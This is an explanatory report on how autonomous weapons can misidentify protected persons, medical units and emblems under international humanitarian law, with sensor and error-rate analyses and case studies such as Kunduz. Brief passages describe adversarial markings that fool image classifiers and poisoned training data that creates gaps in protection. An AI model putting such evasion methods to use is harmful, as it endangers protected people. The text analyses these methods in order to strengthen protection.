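# How autonomous weapons can fail to recognize protected persons, medical units and emblems

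## What the law protects and how an autonomous weapon selects a target

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, forbids attacks on civilians, on soldiers who can no longer defend themselves, on medical and relief workers, and on hospitals, ambulances and important cultural and religious sites. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. It compares its sensor readings with a stored description of a target and strikes whatever matches. An ambulance can match the description of a troop carrier, and a surrendering soldier can produce much the same readings as one about to shoot. The weapon may then strike a protected person or object that nobody chose to attack.

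Most of the rules are in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later Protocols. Additional Protocol I of 1977 has the fullest rules on attacks. It applies mainly to wars between states, and some military powers, including the United States, have not ratified it. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which is mandated to promote and strengthen international humanitarian law, also considers nearly all the protections below to be customary law, which binds every party to a conflict.

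### Who has protection, and how an attacker can know

| Protected | Main legal source | What can show the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | Additional Protocol I, Articles 50 and 51 | Conduct |
| Combatants hors de combat (out of the fight) | Additional Protocol I, Article 41; Article 3 common to the Geneva Conventions | Condition and conduct |
| Medical and religious personnel | First Geneva Convention, Article 24; Additional Protocol I, Article 15 | Mark |
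| Medical units and transports | First Geneva Convention, Articles 19 and 35; Additional Protocol I, Articles 12 and 21 | Mark; for fixed units, location |
| Humanitarian relief staff | Additional Protocol I, Article 71 | Mark or logo; reported location |
| Cultural and religious property | Hague Convention of 1954, Article 4; Additional Protocol I, Article 53 | Location; sometimes a mark |

When a machine selects targets, the visible signs of protection matter more than the legal categories. Medical staff wear an armlet with the protective emblem, which is a red cross, red crescent or red crystal on a white background. Hospitals and ambulances display the same emblem on flags, roofs and doors. Cultural property has a separate sign, a blue and white shield. Relief agencies outside the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement mostly have only their own logos.

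A cathedral or a hospital also stays in one place, so its staff can send its coordinates to both sides, and an armed force can add them to its no-strike list, the record of places its units must not attack. This works badly for an ambulance or a food convoy, whose reported position is soon out of date.

People whose protection depends on their condition or conduct have no identifying mark or fixed location. A combatant is hors de combat after capture, after clearly showing an intention to surrender, or when wounds, sickness or unconsciousness make self-defence impossible, provided that the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Whether they are doing so sometimes depends on intent. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper first issued in October 2025,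 gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief keeps civilian protection if the motive is money but is a lawful target during the theft if the motive is to help the enemy, although a camera would record the same scene in both cases.

The emblem shows legal protection but does not create it. D'Cunha (2024), in *Conceive, standardize, integrate*, describes its purpose as signalling the protections that IHL already gives to medical services and certain humanitarian operations. The preamble of the 2005 treaty that introduced the red crystal derives the duty to respect protected people and objects from their legal status, whether or not they display an emblem. A village clinic with a bare roof therefore has the same protection as a marked hospital, as does a field hospital whose commander has covered the red cross to avoid giving away the position of nearby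 troops. The mark makes an attacker more likely to know that a site is protected. A marked hospital can also lose its protection if people use it to commit acts harmful to the enemy and ignore a warning to stop. Software that read every emblem perfectly would still get some cases wrong, by treating an unmarked clinic as unprotected or a marked hospital as protected after it had lost that status.

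Protective marks and gestures of surrender only work if the other side trusts them, so IHL prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting trust in a legal protection. Examples include feigning surrender or wounds in order to attack, and launching an ambush from a vehicle marked with a red cross. The enemy has a reason to fake any signal that stops a weapon from firing.

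### What makes a weapon autonomous

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that applies force in response to information from its sensors, which may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. The weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence, and a landmine is a crude example.

States have not agreed on their own definition of an autonomous weapon, and are discussing one in the Group of Governmental Experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes the draft that the Group's chair circulated in June 2026, which covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. Many in the Group exclude mines because a mine merely reacts to whatever touches or approaches it and a CCW protocol already regulates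 it. The ICRC's wider definition is more useful for understanding recognition failures because it includes mines, the simplest example of how a weapon strikes the wrong thing.

Remotely piloted drones differ from autonomous weapons, even though the aircraft may look identical. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024), in *A next-generation protective emblem*, note that drones can fly autonomously or under the control of an operator in a distant command centre. If that operator watches the video, picks the target and releases the weapon, the system is not autonomous in the relevant sense. The operator may misread the video, but a person has looked at it. A system also isn't autonomous in this sense merely because it navigates by itself or fires a missile that homes in on a target a person has chosen.

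Software that advises human targeters is also distinct from an autonomous weapon. Project Maven, a United States programme, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images for analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly combines intelligence from several sources to suggest targets. Sari explains that at least one human decision comes between such a system's output and any use of force, but he adds that this decision can be reduced to confirming the output. An analyst can refuse a suggestion or ask for another image, but one who approves a bad suggestion in a few seconds may protect a clinic no better than an autonomous weapon would.

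### One strike, step by step

Every autonomous weapon needs a target profile, the generalized description that sensor data must match before the weapon strikes. *Target profiles* (2019), a paper by the British weapons policy non-profit Article 36, divides the process of selecting and striking a target into sensor, analysis and force, and illustrates it with mines. An anti-vehicle mine might explode under any load above 150 kilograms. It is meant for enemy vehicles, but an ambulance is also heavy enough to set it off. A profile never exactly matches the intended targets. A narrow profile will miss some of them, while a crude one will include more things by accident, so its user has to be stricter about where to deploy the weapon.

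The SMArt 155, an artillery shell from a joint venture of the German companies Diehl and Rheinmetall, goes through the same stages with much better sensors. The German army has had it since about 2000. Article 36 (2013) used it as an example when asking how far computer programming can count as human control.

The crew activate the weapon when they fire the gun. They aim at an area where they expect enemy armour, without choosing a particular vehicle. The area can be up to 27.5 kilometres away, according to Janes' *New serial production of SMArt 155 slated for 2024*. Above it, the shell ejects two submunitions, each a small bomb with its own sensors and warhead.

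Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, describes how each submunition slows, opens a parachute and rotates as it falls, so that its sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral. The sensors measure infrared radiation and use millimetre-wave radar both actively, by sending out a signal, and passively, by picking up natural emissions. He puts the search area at 35,000 square metres, about five football pitches. Hinck and colleagues give a radius of around 150 metres, or roughly twice that area. The two figures would agree if the larger one covers both submunitions.

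The shell's software then checks the object's shape, material properties and temperature, according to Hinck and colleagues, most of whom work at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg. An object that meets two of these three criteria counts as a match, and no human operator confirms the result.

After a match, the warhead detonates and the explosion forms a metal plate into a slug, which hits the vehicle from above, where armour is usually weakest. Such slugs typically travel at more than two kilometres per second. If the submunition falls to a set height without finding a match, it destroys itself.

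The two-out-of-three rule presumably helps against targets that are partly hidden or have gone cold, since a tank with its engine off still has the right shape and metal. But the rule also means that more things can trigger a strike. Read literally, it would let a steel lorry with a warm engine pass on material and temperature alone, though whether that could happen depends on how tightly the makers have set each test. Jenzen-Jones reports that recent weapons of this class are better at telling military from civilian vehicles, and that older ones still in service have only a limited ability to do so. He adds that selectivity is meant both to limit unintended harm and to save expensive munitions for the most valuable targets. A 2002 American memo put the price of one SMArt 155 at $50,000 to $60,000.

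None of the three criteria concerns whether a target is protected. An armoured ambulance built on the hull of a troop carrier could satisfy all of them, and a red cross on its side would not change its shape, its metal or the heat of its engine. The SMArt 155 can therefore hit the ambulance even when it works as its makers intended. Similarly, a tank still matches the profile after its crew climb out with their hands up.

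### Why the ICRC puts the legal judgment at activation

IHL binds people, not weapons, so a person has to judge whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, that person does not know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. The ICRC concludes that the user must make the judgment when activating the weapon, since no human decision follows. The user has to be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes after launch. The ICRC accepts that lawyers disagree about when an "attack" begins, and supports its choice of activation with the CCW's rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

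Target selection is difficult because the legal status of people and objects can change. A civilian truck carrying soldiers to the front for an army is a military objective only while it is used that way. An hour later the same truck, or one that looks like it, may be carrying families away from the fighting. A person's status can change in seconds, as when a soldier falls wounded. The status of military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships, changes least. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to targets of this kind, and to limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes.

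How long a weapon searches for targets makes a large difference. The SMArt 155 finishes its search soon after the gun fires. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters whose signals match its library, can search for two and a half hours. If the radar goes silent before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack. This safeguard responds only to the radar signal, the one feature the weapon was built to detect.

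Sari disputes the ICRC's account. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and he argues that this duty applies to the actual object under attack, not to a category of objects. Before launch, the operator can decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets. But nobody can verify a particular radar until the weapon has found it, so the duty continues after activation and the machine has to do part of the verification. The duty to assess proportionality also continues after launch. Proportionality is the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain. Sari sees three ways to satisfy it after launch. The weapon can send its data back to a human, which is slow. It can make the assessment itself, which current AI does badly. Or its makers can program it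 to break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian objects appear to be at risk, which makes it much less useful.

Sari's description of how these weapons work is hard to fault, because a sensor does identify something after launch. But for the armoured ambulance, the two views have nearly the same consequence. A sensor that has no test for protection does not make the ambulance any safer, so its safety depends entirely on whether the gun crew and their commander had reason to expect an ambulance in the area.

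### How armed forces use these weapons now

Armed forces have so far mostly avoided using autonomous weapons where they might encounter protected persons or objects. The ICRC reports that they typically use them against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and almost all are supervised by a human operator who can intervene. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, has been used this way since 1980. Medical transports are unlikely to approach a warship at the speed of a missile. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they caused civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The SMArt 155 falls between these cases because its intended targets are plainly military, but nobody supervises its submunitions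 as they descend.

These limits are largely a matter of practice, and the ICRC sees them loosening. Militaries are building AI into targeting, developing swarms, and investing in "offensive" autonomous weapons such as loitering munitions, which wait over an area for a target to appear. They are also widening the range of targets and situations for autonomous weapons. Towns and roads contain far more protected people and vehicles than the open sea, and an enemy has good reason to jam or deceive the sensors.

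The SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, shows how small the step from human to autonomous target selection can be. Before a strike, its software learns what a type of target looks like, then searches for it in the camera image. Sari writes that a pilot normally assigns each bomb its target. Rafael says the customer's own policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else when it cannot find that target.

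## Recognizing emblems, medical units and protected buildings

A red cross on a roof can stop an autonomous weapon from striking only if the sensor detects it, the software identifies it, and the program treats it as a reason not to strike. The SMArt 155's target profile does not account for protected status. Its makers could add a test for the emblem, but in many conditions the sensor would not detect the emblem.

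### Distance and resolution

In 1989 and 1990 the ICRC, with help from the Swiss army and a British lifeboat service, measured how far away people can see the emblem. Cauderay (1990), in *Visibility of the distinctive emblem on medical establishments, units, and transports*, reports that on a fair morning observers in the air could not see the one-metre emblem on an ambulance from 1,000 metres, the closest distance they tried. They could no longer recognize a five-metre flag at 3,000 metres. Weather that good occurs on about one day in five. Two-metre red crosses on a lifeboat were recognizable up to about 700 metres and unrecognizable beyond 900. Red crescents were harder to make out than red crosses of the same size.

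Eberlin (1982) had already warned in *The identification of medical aircraft in periods of armed conflict* that homing missiles can hit a medical aircraft from farther away than anyone can see its emblem. A missile gets closer as it flies, but at 250 metres a second it covers the last 700 metres in under three seconds.

For a camera, the limit depends on how many pixels the emblem fills. The usual standard is the Johnson criteria, which the American night-vision researcher John Johnson worked out in 1958. He measured detail in cycles. A cycle is a light stripe next to a dark one, so it needs at least two pixels. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) gives his thresholds for a 50% chance of success. Observers needed about one cycle across an object to detect it, four to recognize its class (such as a tank or a jeep) and 6.4 to identify which member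 of the class it was. Identification therefore takes about 13 pixels across the object.

Suppose a camera with a 30° field of view is pointed at a two-metre emblem one kilometre away. At that distance, the image covers a width of 536 metres (2 × 1,000 × tan 15°). If a thermal sensor is 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers 84 centimetres and the emblem spans 2.4 pixels. On a daylight camera 1,920 pixels wide, the emblem spans about 7 pixels.

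A formula developed from Johnson's later work converts these numbers into probabilities. Let $r$ be the number of cycles on the object divided by the number needed for a 50% chance of success. With unlimited viewing time, the chance of success is $r^E/(1+r^E)$, where $E = 2.7 + 0.7r$.

| Camera with a 30° lens | Pixels across a 2 m emblem at 1 km | Chance of identification | Distance at which the emblem spans 13 pixels |
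|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, 640 pixels wide | 2.4 | About 1% | About 180 m |
| Daylight, 1,920 pixels wide | 7.2 | About 14% | About 550 m |

These figures are rough. Johnson tested human observers on military objects, and recognizing a bold cross on a white square may take less detail than telling two tanks apart. The lifeboat test suggests that it does. Good eyesight resolves about as much detail as the daylight camera in this example, and in that camera's image the emblem would span 10 pixels at 700 metres and 8 at 900. However, the two-metre width used here is that of the white square. In the ICRC's standard ambulance emblem, the red cross is only 1.3 metres across and its arms are 40 centimetres wide, about half a thermal pixel. Sjaardema and colleagues add that clutter, viewing angle and weather shift the thresholds.

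With a longer lens that narrows its field of view to about 17°, the daylight camera would reach 13 pixels at one kilometre. The thermal camera would need a field of view of less than 6°. But a narrower view covers less ground at a time, and a weapon that has to find its own targets must search a large area.

### Darkness, smoke and heat

At night, the type of sensor matters more than the number of pixels. In Cauderay's tests, observers using image intensifiers, which amplify faint light, could clearly see most of the one-metre painted boards at up to 200 metres. A thermal camera showed none of the crosses, even from 50 metres. Engine heat masked the crosses on the ambulances.

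Loye (1997), in *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras*, explains that thermal cameras detect differences in temperature, not colour. Red and white paint on the same door are equally warm, so a painted red cross doesn't show at any resolution. Thermal cameras can also see through smoke, foliage and light rain. A weapon that uses one may therefore detect an ambulance in smoke that a daylight camera would have missed, without detecting the cross painted on it.

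By the mid-1990s the ICRC had a partial remedy, an adhesive tape that looks warmer or colder than the background. In November 1995 it put four flags with taped crosses, from two to ten metres wide, on a roof, and an aircraft with a thermal camera filmed them by day and night. The crosses were visible, though their size affected how well they showed and a film of dew made them fainter. Smaller crosses on a lifeboat had been hard to see in continuous rain. Tape also doesn't increase the number of pixels an emblem fills, which is still only 2.4 for a two-metre emblem one kilometre away.

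Some cruise missiles navigate by comparing the height of the ground with a stored map. Hinck and colleagues suggest that medics could lay out a field hospital in the shape of a cross that such a missile would recognize. This marker would need no light or heat. It might work for a large camp, but not for an ambulance.

When the emblem is hidden or too small to detect, a weapon has only the vehicle's shape to identify it by, and armies often use one hull for several jobs. Hinck and colleagues list the German Boxer and Fuchs, the American M113 and the British FV432 among vehicles that serve both combat troops and medics. They include a photograph of two vehicles from the FV432 family, one belonging to engineers and the other to medics, and the small emblems are almost the only way to tell them apart. If a branch or mud covered the medical vehicle's emblem, a weapon's sensors would detect what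 appeared to be an ordinary armoured vehicle.

### What went wrong when people were aiming

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130U gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). MSF counted 42 dead. The crew thought they were attacking a Taliban-held building some 400 metres away that roughly matched the hospital's description. According to the *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* by CENTCOM, the American command for the region, the hospital had no internationally recognized symbol that the crew could readily see at night. MSF had sent the right coordinates and the site was on the no-strike list, but the crew could not readily access the list. The American Society of International Law adds that the aircraft took off early, before anyone had uploaded the coordinates of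 protected sites.

Slate (2016) reported that New York Times reporter Joseph Goldstein disputed the finding about the symbol. He wrote that the building was brightly lit and had a large flag with MSF's name spread on its roof. Both accounts may be true, because MSF's flag shows a logo, not a protective emblem. Software trained only on the red cross, crescent and crystal would not have recognized it. If the aircraft had carried the hospital's coordinates, the crew would have had another chance to notice the mistake, whatever was on the roof.

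Saudi-led forces repeatedly hit hospitals in Yemen. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, write that these hospitals had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent, and that the attackers mistook them for military targets. They say the same of the hospital in Kunduz, where the official inquiry found no such emblem, so their claim about markings in Yemen deserves some caution. Mistaken identity is still a plausible explanation, because most of the Yemen attacks, like the one in Kunduz, were "dynamic". Forces chose the target at short notice, when they are least likely to consult a list of protected sites.

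The paper also draws on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were harmed. In some, commanders had accepted the harm in exchange for a military gain. Most resulted from human error, when people either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for fighters. They often mistakenly saw hostile intent in what someone was doing. An emblem detector could have helped in few of these cases, since most civilians have no emblem.

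The World Central Kitchen attack combined several of these errors. On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones struck three of the charity's vehicles in Gaza one after another, killing seven aid workers. The next day, Bellingcat's *Strike That Killed World Central Kitchen Workers Bears Hallmarks of Israeli Precision* (2024) judged that the logo on a vehicle's roof was probably visible from above, depending on the drone's optics. The Israeli military's inquiry found that the drone operators could not see the roof stickers at night. The BBC's *Gaza aid convoy strike* reports that a journalist who watched the footage at an Israeli briefing thought it appeared to confirm this. The Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024) repeats the Israeli finding without disputing it. Mark Binskin, the retired air chief marshal who wrote the report,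 had watched the unedited video and recommends markers that work by day and night.

The invisible stickers were only part of the problem. World Central Kitchen had given the military details of its vehicles, staff and route, but these never reached the brigade or the drone operator. A local guard on one of the aid trucks had fired into the air, so the brigade staff took the guards for Hamas. An operator then mistakenly thought he saw someone put a gun into one of the charity's vehicles. After the first strike, the brigade fired on the other two vehicles without identifying them again, in breach of its own rules. Binskin suspects confirmation bias. A visible logo might have stopped the attack, but the staff had already decided they were looking at Hamas.

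Recognition software offers little protection against deliberate attacks, since someone who wants to hit a medic can switch it off or even use it to find ambulances. Hinck and colleagues reproduce video frames from drones about to drop explosives on soldiers, including two paramedics with a man on a stretcher, and call such attacks violations of the Geneva Conventions. Misrecognition seems an unlikely excuse when a drone's camera has a clear view of a stretcher. Chatham House notes that in some recent conflicts, armed forces and medical organizations have chosen not to mark their facilities at all. Anyone who expects deliberate attacks has good reason not to display an emblem, even one that weapons can recognize more easily.

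### A weapon that can only call off a strike

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think that armed forces should put emblem recognition into weapons anyway. They distinguish two kinds of ethical software. A "maximally-just" system would work out which attacks are permissible, including whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, which they consider too hard and too risky for now. Under their more limited "minimally-just" system, or MinAI, people choose the target as usual, and the weapon looks for protected symbols, protected places and signs of surrender. MinAI can never start an attack, but it aborts one and logs the decision if it finds any of these that the people who planned the attack did not expect.

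Software that stops an attack when it detects a red cross is appealing because, if it misses one, the people under the cross are no worse off than they would have been without the software. A false detection makes the attacker forgo a lawful strike. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues call this approach a safety net.

The argument holds only if commanders behave as they did before. A commander who trusts MinAI may fire into a town that he would otherwise have avoided, and each emblem it misses there can lead to deaths. The argument is also weaker for autonomous weapons. When a person has picked the target, MinAI provides a second check. In an autonomous weapon, it would run after the target profile had produced a match, and no person would have judged that particular vehicle.

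To show that the recognition step is feasible, Devitt and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, on video of a mobile military hospital. The detector draws a labeled box around each object it finds. It marked the tents and trucks, and inside some of those boxes it marked a red cross. A simple rule can then match the cross to the tent. The paper presents the results as a set of example frames, which show that standard software can find a clear red cross. The frames don't show how often the software misses a cross, how often it raises a false alarm, or how quickly its performance drops with distance, dust or a bad angle. They also don't show whether it can finish in time on the modest processors that, according to Hinck and colleagues, drones and missiles usually carry.

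The paper suggests that this technology might have saved medical workers in Yemen. Perhaps it would have, if the attackers were using daylight cameras at close range. Image recognition has improved a great deal since these proposals, and better software would make fewer errors on clear pictures, but it can't recover a cross that a thermal camera didn't record.

### False, altered and missing emblems

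If a painted red cross reliably stopped an autonomous weapon from attacking, tank crews would have a strong incentive to paint one on their tanks. Doing so is illegal even if they never open fire, and using the disguise in an attack can amount to perfidy. But the threat of punishment varies, and the Swiss Institute of Comparative Law finds that patchy national laws make misuse of the emblems more likely to go unpunished.

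Galliott and Scholz reply that an army can check suspicious emblems with the Red Cross. If an emblem is false, the army can program the weapon to expect it, so that the weapon no longer aborts. This works for a building that analysts have watched for days, but not for a weapon searching a wide area, where a tank painted with a cross that morning would be unexpected and trigger an abort. Devitt and colleagues propose that the software should also check the vehicle's silhouette to detect when a red cross is on a tank. That would catch a crude fake. But an armoured ambulance also has a red cross on a military hull, and a rule that gives the hull more weight than the cross would treat it as a target. The designer has to choose between sparing some disguised troop carriers and striking some genuine ambulances, and an army that has lost soldiers to a false ambulance will be tempted to accept striking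 genuine ones.

An enemy can also attack the software. Researchers put marks resembling wear and tear on images of stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a 45-mph speed limit sign. By the same method, someone could keep a weapon from detecting a hospital's cross while people saw only a weathered sign, or paint a cross that only the weapon could detect. Galliott and Scholz answer that the experimenters had cropped the signs by hand. A second team used a detector that had to find the sign in the scene first, and it recognized the stop sign every time. The criticism is fair, but the second test shows only that one trick failed against one kind of detector, and Galliott and Scholz accept that more research is necessary.

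They also want Red Cross images and the recognition code to be open to everyone, so that poorer countries can use them and researchers can find flaws, though an enemy could study the same code. Hinck and colleagues warn of a related danger, that someone could slip manipulated pictures into the training data to create a gap in protection and exploit it later.

Many protected people have no emblem for software to detect. The trucks that carried World Central Kitchen's food were unmarked because the charity feared looters. Clinics may occupy tents or ordinary houses. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law points out that IHL provides no sign for civilians as such. IHL instead relies on commanders to identify military objectives positively, so the absence of an emblem must never count as evidence that a target is lawful. MinAI is consistent with this rule in principle, but a weapon that strikes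 whenever it detects a match and no cross comes close to breaking it.

### Location lists for cathedrals, mosques and hospitals

For fixed buildings, a list of coordinates is better than recognition. It works at night and through smoke, and it covers a mosque or museum that displays no blue and white shield, without the weapon having to recognize the building. A tank crew can't get onto the list by painting an emblem on their tank. Galliott and Scholz suggest programming the locations of religious sites, schools and hospitals into weapons. For a simpler munition such as the SMArt 155, the gun crew can check the list themselves. If the munition searches a radius of about 150 metres, they need to keep every listed site outside that circle, with a margin for error in where the shell arrives.

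The weak point of a no-strike list is getting it to the person or system about to fire. In Kunduz, the list was correct, but the aircraft took off without it. A weapon could carry its own copy and stay unarmed until someone has loaded a recent one, which would be a simple safeguard against that failure. It would still need accurate data on its own position, and jamming of satellite navigation could put it on the wrong side of a boundary. The list may also omit small shrines and new field clinics.

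Coordinates also don't show what is happening inside a site. If troops move into a monastery, it may become a lawful target under strict conditions, but a person has to make that decision. A weapon that avoids listed sites will sometimes spare a legitimate target, which seems acceptable for cultural property because it can't be replaced.

### The warning before a medical unit loses protection

Under Article 21 of the First Geneva Convention and Article 13 of Additional Protocol I, an attacker must warn a misused hospital before attacking it and, where appropriate, set a reasonable time limit. Only harmful acts outside the unit's humanitarian duties can justify the warning. Some things that look suspicious do not count as harmful acts, such as medical staff carrying light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, armed guards protecting the building, and rifles taken from the wounded.

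To apply this rule by itself, an autonomous weapon would need to tell a sentry at the door from a sniper on the roof, deliver a warning that the staff receive and understand, wait, and then judge whether they had complied. These tasks are difficult, and people struggle even with the communication. World Central Kitchen was not a medical unit, but its case shows how slowly a message can travel. When the Israeli liaison office became worried about gunmen on the convoy, it tried to reach the charity's staff in Gaza and then reached the charity's headquarters in the United States, which sent text messages to a worker at the warehouse. The exchange apparently continued after the drones had struck.

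The sensible design therefore treats every recognized medical unit as off limits and leaves any exception to a person. A commander could issue the warning, wait for the deadline and only then authorize an attack on that one site. The staff may still comply after launch, so someone has to be able to call the weapon back. A munition that circles for two hours and keeps a radio link allows this. The crew can't recall an unsupervised shell like the SMArt 155, so the deadline for any warning has to pass before they fire.

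## Recognizing people who are wounded or surrendering, and the proposed ban on targeting people

A hospital can paint an emblem on its roof and report its coordinates, but the only evidence that a soldier who has just dropped a rifle is protected is what that soldier is doing at that moment. Software has to interpret that behaviour, which is much harder than finding a symbol.

### What a sensor would have to interpret

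IHL has no single agreed sign of surrender. The ICRC notes that states disagree even about the white flag. Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic regard it as a sign of surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States regard it as a request to talk. The person holding the flag should be safe either way, because the Hague Regulations of 1907 protect an envoy who advances under a white flag. The disagreement matters more for the rest of the group. A weapon must spare them if the flag means that everyone is surrendering, but they may still be lawful targets if it only means that the group wants to talk.

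Gestures are also hard to interpret. The ICRC compares a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Both soldiers move their arms and change the position of the weapon, so the sensor readings could be similar.

Wounded people behave in even more varied ways. The ICRC's examples include lying unconscious, gesturing incoherently in pain, and moving towards the enemy's lines to surrender and get medical care. Someone who approaches the enemy for treatment is moving in the same direction as an attacker. A wound alone doesn't show that someone is protected, because a wounded soldier who keeps shooting is still a lawful target.

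A person's status can change within seconds. A weapon that correctly identified a fighter when it began its dive may reach someone who has since been wounded or has surrendered. The weapon would have to keep checking until impact and be able to turn away.

Distance makes all of this harder. With the 640-pixel thermal camera and 30° lens from the earlier example, a standing adult one kilometre away appears about two pixels tall, so raised arms would not show. At 100 metres, the person appears about 21 pixels tall and an arm about one pixel wide. The software might then make out the gesture, but a munition diving at 50 metres a second would hit two seconds later.

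### Sparrow's argument about time

Many ordinary weapons can't recognize surrender. An artillery shell already in the air can kill a soldier who raises a white flag, and few people think this makes artillery unlawful. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects a person whom the attacker recognizes, or should recognize in the circumstances, as hors de combat, and a gun crew 20 kilometres away often has no way of knowing that a soldier is surrendering.

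The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) whether the same excuse applies to autonomous weapons. He concludes that if the enemy has little time to surrender between launch and impact, a weapon's inability to recognize surrender does not make its use unethical. If the weapon is highly autonomous or stays active for a long time, he expects its use to remain controversial until it can recognize surrender reliably.

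By this reasoning, the SMArt 155 is close to an ordinary shell because its search is short. But if a munition searches for people for two hours, soldiers below may see it, realize they cannot escape, and try to surrender while it is still searching. The commander could have foreseen this at launch, so claiming that nobody could have known would be a weak excuse.

### Classifying posture from video

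Hinck and colleagues propose software that would classify a person's posture from visible and thermal video. Galliott and Scholz's minimally-just AI would need something similar to detect signs of surrender.

Using both thermal and daylight cameras makes sense, because a thermal camera works at night and a daylight camera can show a dropped rifle or a bandage. But unwounded soldiers also lie down to shoot, hide and rest. To distinguish them from casualties, the developers would need many labelled recordings of people lying wounded, surrendering and fighting, filmed from above in different seasons, clothing and terrain. Real footage is scarce and often ambiguous even to the people labelling it. Actors can provide more, but they may not move like people who are in shock or bleeding.

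Fighters can also fake an injury. A fighter who plays dead only to survive, not to attack, does not commit perfidy and so has little legal reason to stop. Better software will not necessarily solve this, because someone who fakes an injury well may look the same on video as a real casualty.

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how accurately a weapon can recognize surrender or incapacity in battle. The posture classifier is a proposal, and good results on clean video of cooperative volunteers would be weak evidence of how well it would perform over a battlefield.

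### What a 10% error rate would mean

A made-up example shows what such a measurement would have to cover. Suppose autonomous weapons encounter 1,000 people, of whom 950 are fighters and 50 are hors de combat. The recognizer misses 10% of those who are hors de combat and wrongly classifies 5% of the fighters as protected. The weapons therefore strike 5 protected people and spare the other 45, along with about 48 fighters. Fewer than half of the roughly 93 people classified as protected are in fact protected.

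The designers can adjust this balance. Recognition software typically gives each person a score, and the weapon holds fire when the score passes a threshold. To estimate the effect of moving the threshold, we can assume that each group's scores follow a bell curve and that both curves have the same width. Given the error rates above, the centres of the curves are then 2.93 standard deviations apart (1.28 + 1.65). From this distance, we can calculate both error rates for any other threshold.

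| Score needed to spare someone | Protected people missed | Fighters wrongly spared | Protected people struck | Total spared | Share of those spared who are protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 27% | 1% | 14 | 46 | 79% |
| Medium | 10% | 5% | 5 | 93 | 49% |
| Low | 2% | 19% | 1 | 231 | 21% |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low saves four protected people and spares another 134 fighters. A commander whose troops are under fire from those fighters may well refuse to lower it. Raising the threshold from medium to high kills about nine more protected people, and no one could tell by looking at the weapon that the setting had been changed.

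Faking injury makes this trade-off worse. If 190 of the 950 fighters learn to fake it convincingly by lying down, the medium setting spares about 171 of them, plus 38 of the other fighters. The weapons then spare 254 people in total, of whom only 45 are protected. The army would have a strong incentive to raise the threshold, and the weapons would then attack more people who are genuinely wounded.

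The number of people wrongly struck also depends on how many are hors de combat. After a heavy bombardment, 300 of the 1,000 people might be, and the same recognizer would then strike 30 of them. A single accuracy figure from a test range would not show this.

### When the use of such weapons may deny quarter

Article 40 of Additional Protocol I prohibits denial of quarter, which means ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. The usual example is an order to take no prisoners, but the ICRC argues that choosing certain weapons may also break the rule. Depending on the circumstances, this could include using anti-personnel autonomous weapons that cannot recognize a clear surrender or a defenceless person and hold their fire. The risk is greatest with swarms or other large-scale use, where commanders can expect repeated strikes on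 people already hors de combat.

Hitoshi Nasu, a legal scholar quoted by the ICRC, is less cautious. He writes that deploying such weapons when they cannot identify and spare victims of war would be contrary to the prohibition.

The ICRC's emphasis on scale seems right, because an error rate that looks tolerable for a single munition can still leave few survivors under a swarm. Suppose the 50 people from the example lie in the open while one munition after another passes over them. If each pass carried an independent 10% chance of mistakenly hitting each person, five passes would hit 41% of them, or about 20 people, and ten passes would hit about 33. In practice the errors would partly repeat, because software that misreads one person's posture will probably misread it again and keep recognizing the others correctly. The number hit after five passes would then be between 5 and 20.

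A commander who briefly uses one such weapon against troops who are plainly fighting is less clearly denying quarter, because that use looks much more like firing an artillery shell. The answer also depends largely on whether fighting "on the basis" of no survivors requires someone to want that result, or only to foresee it and carry on. The ICRC's argument relies on what a commander could expect.

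### The case for letting machines target people

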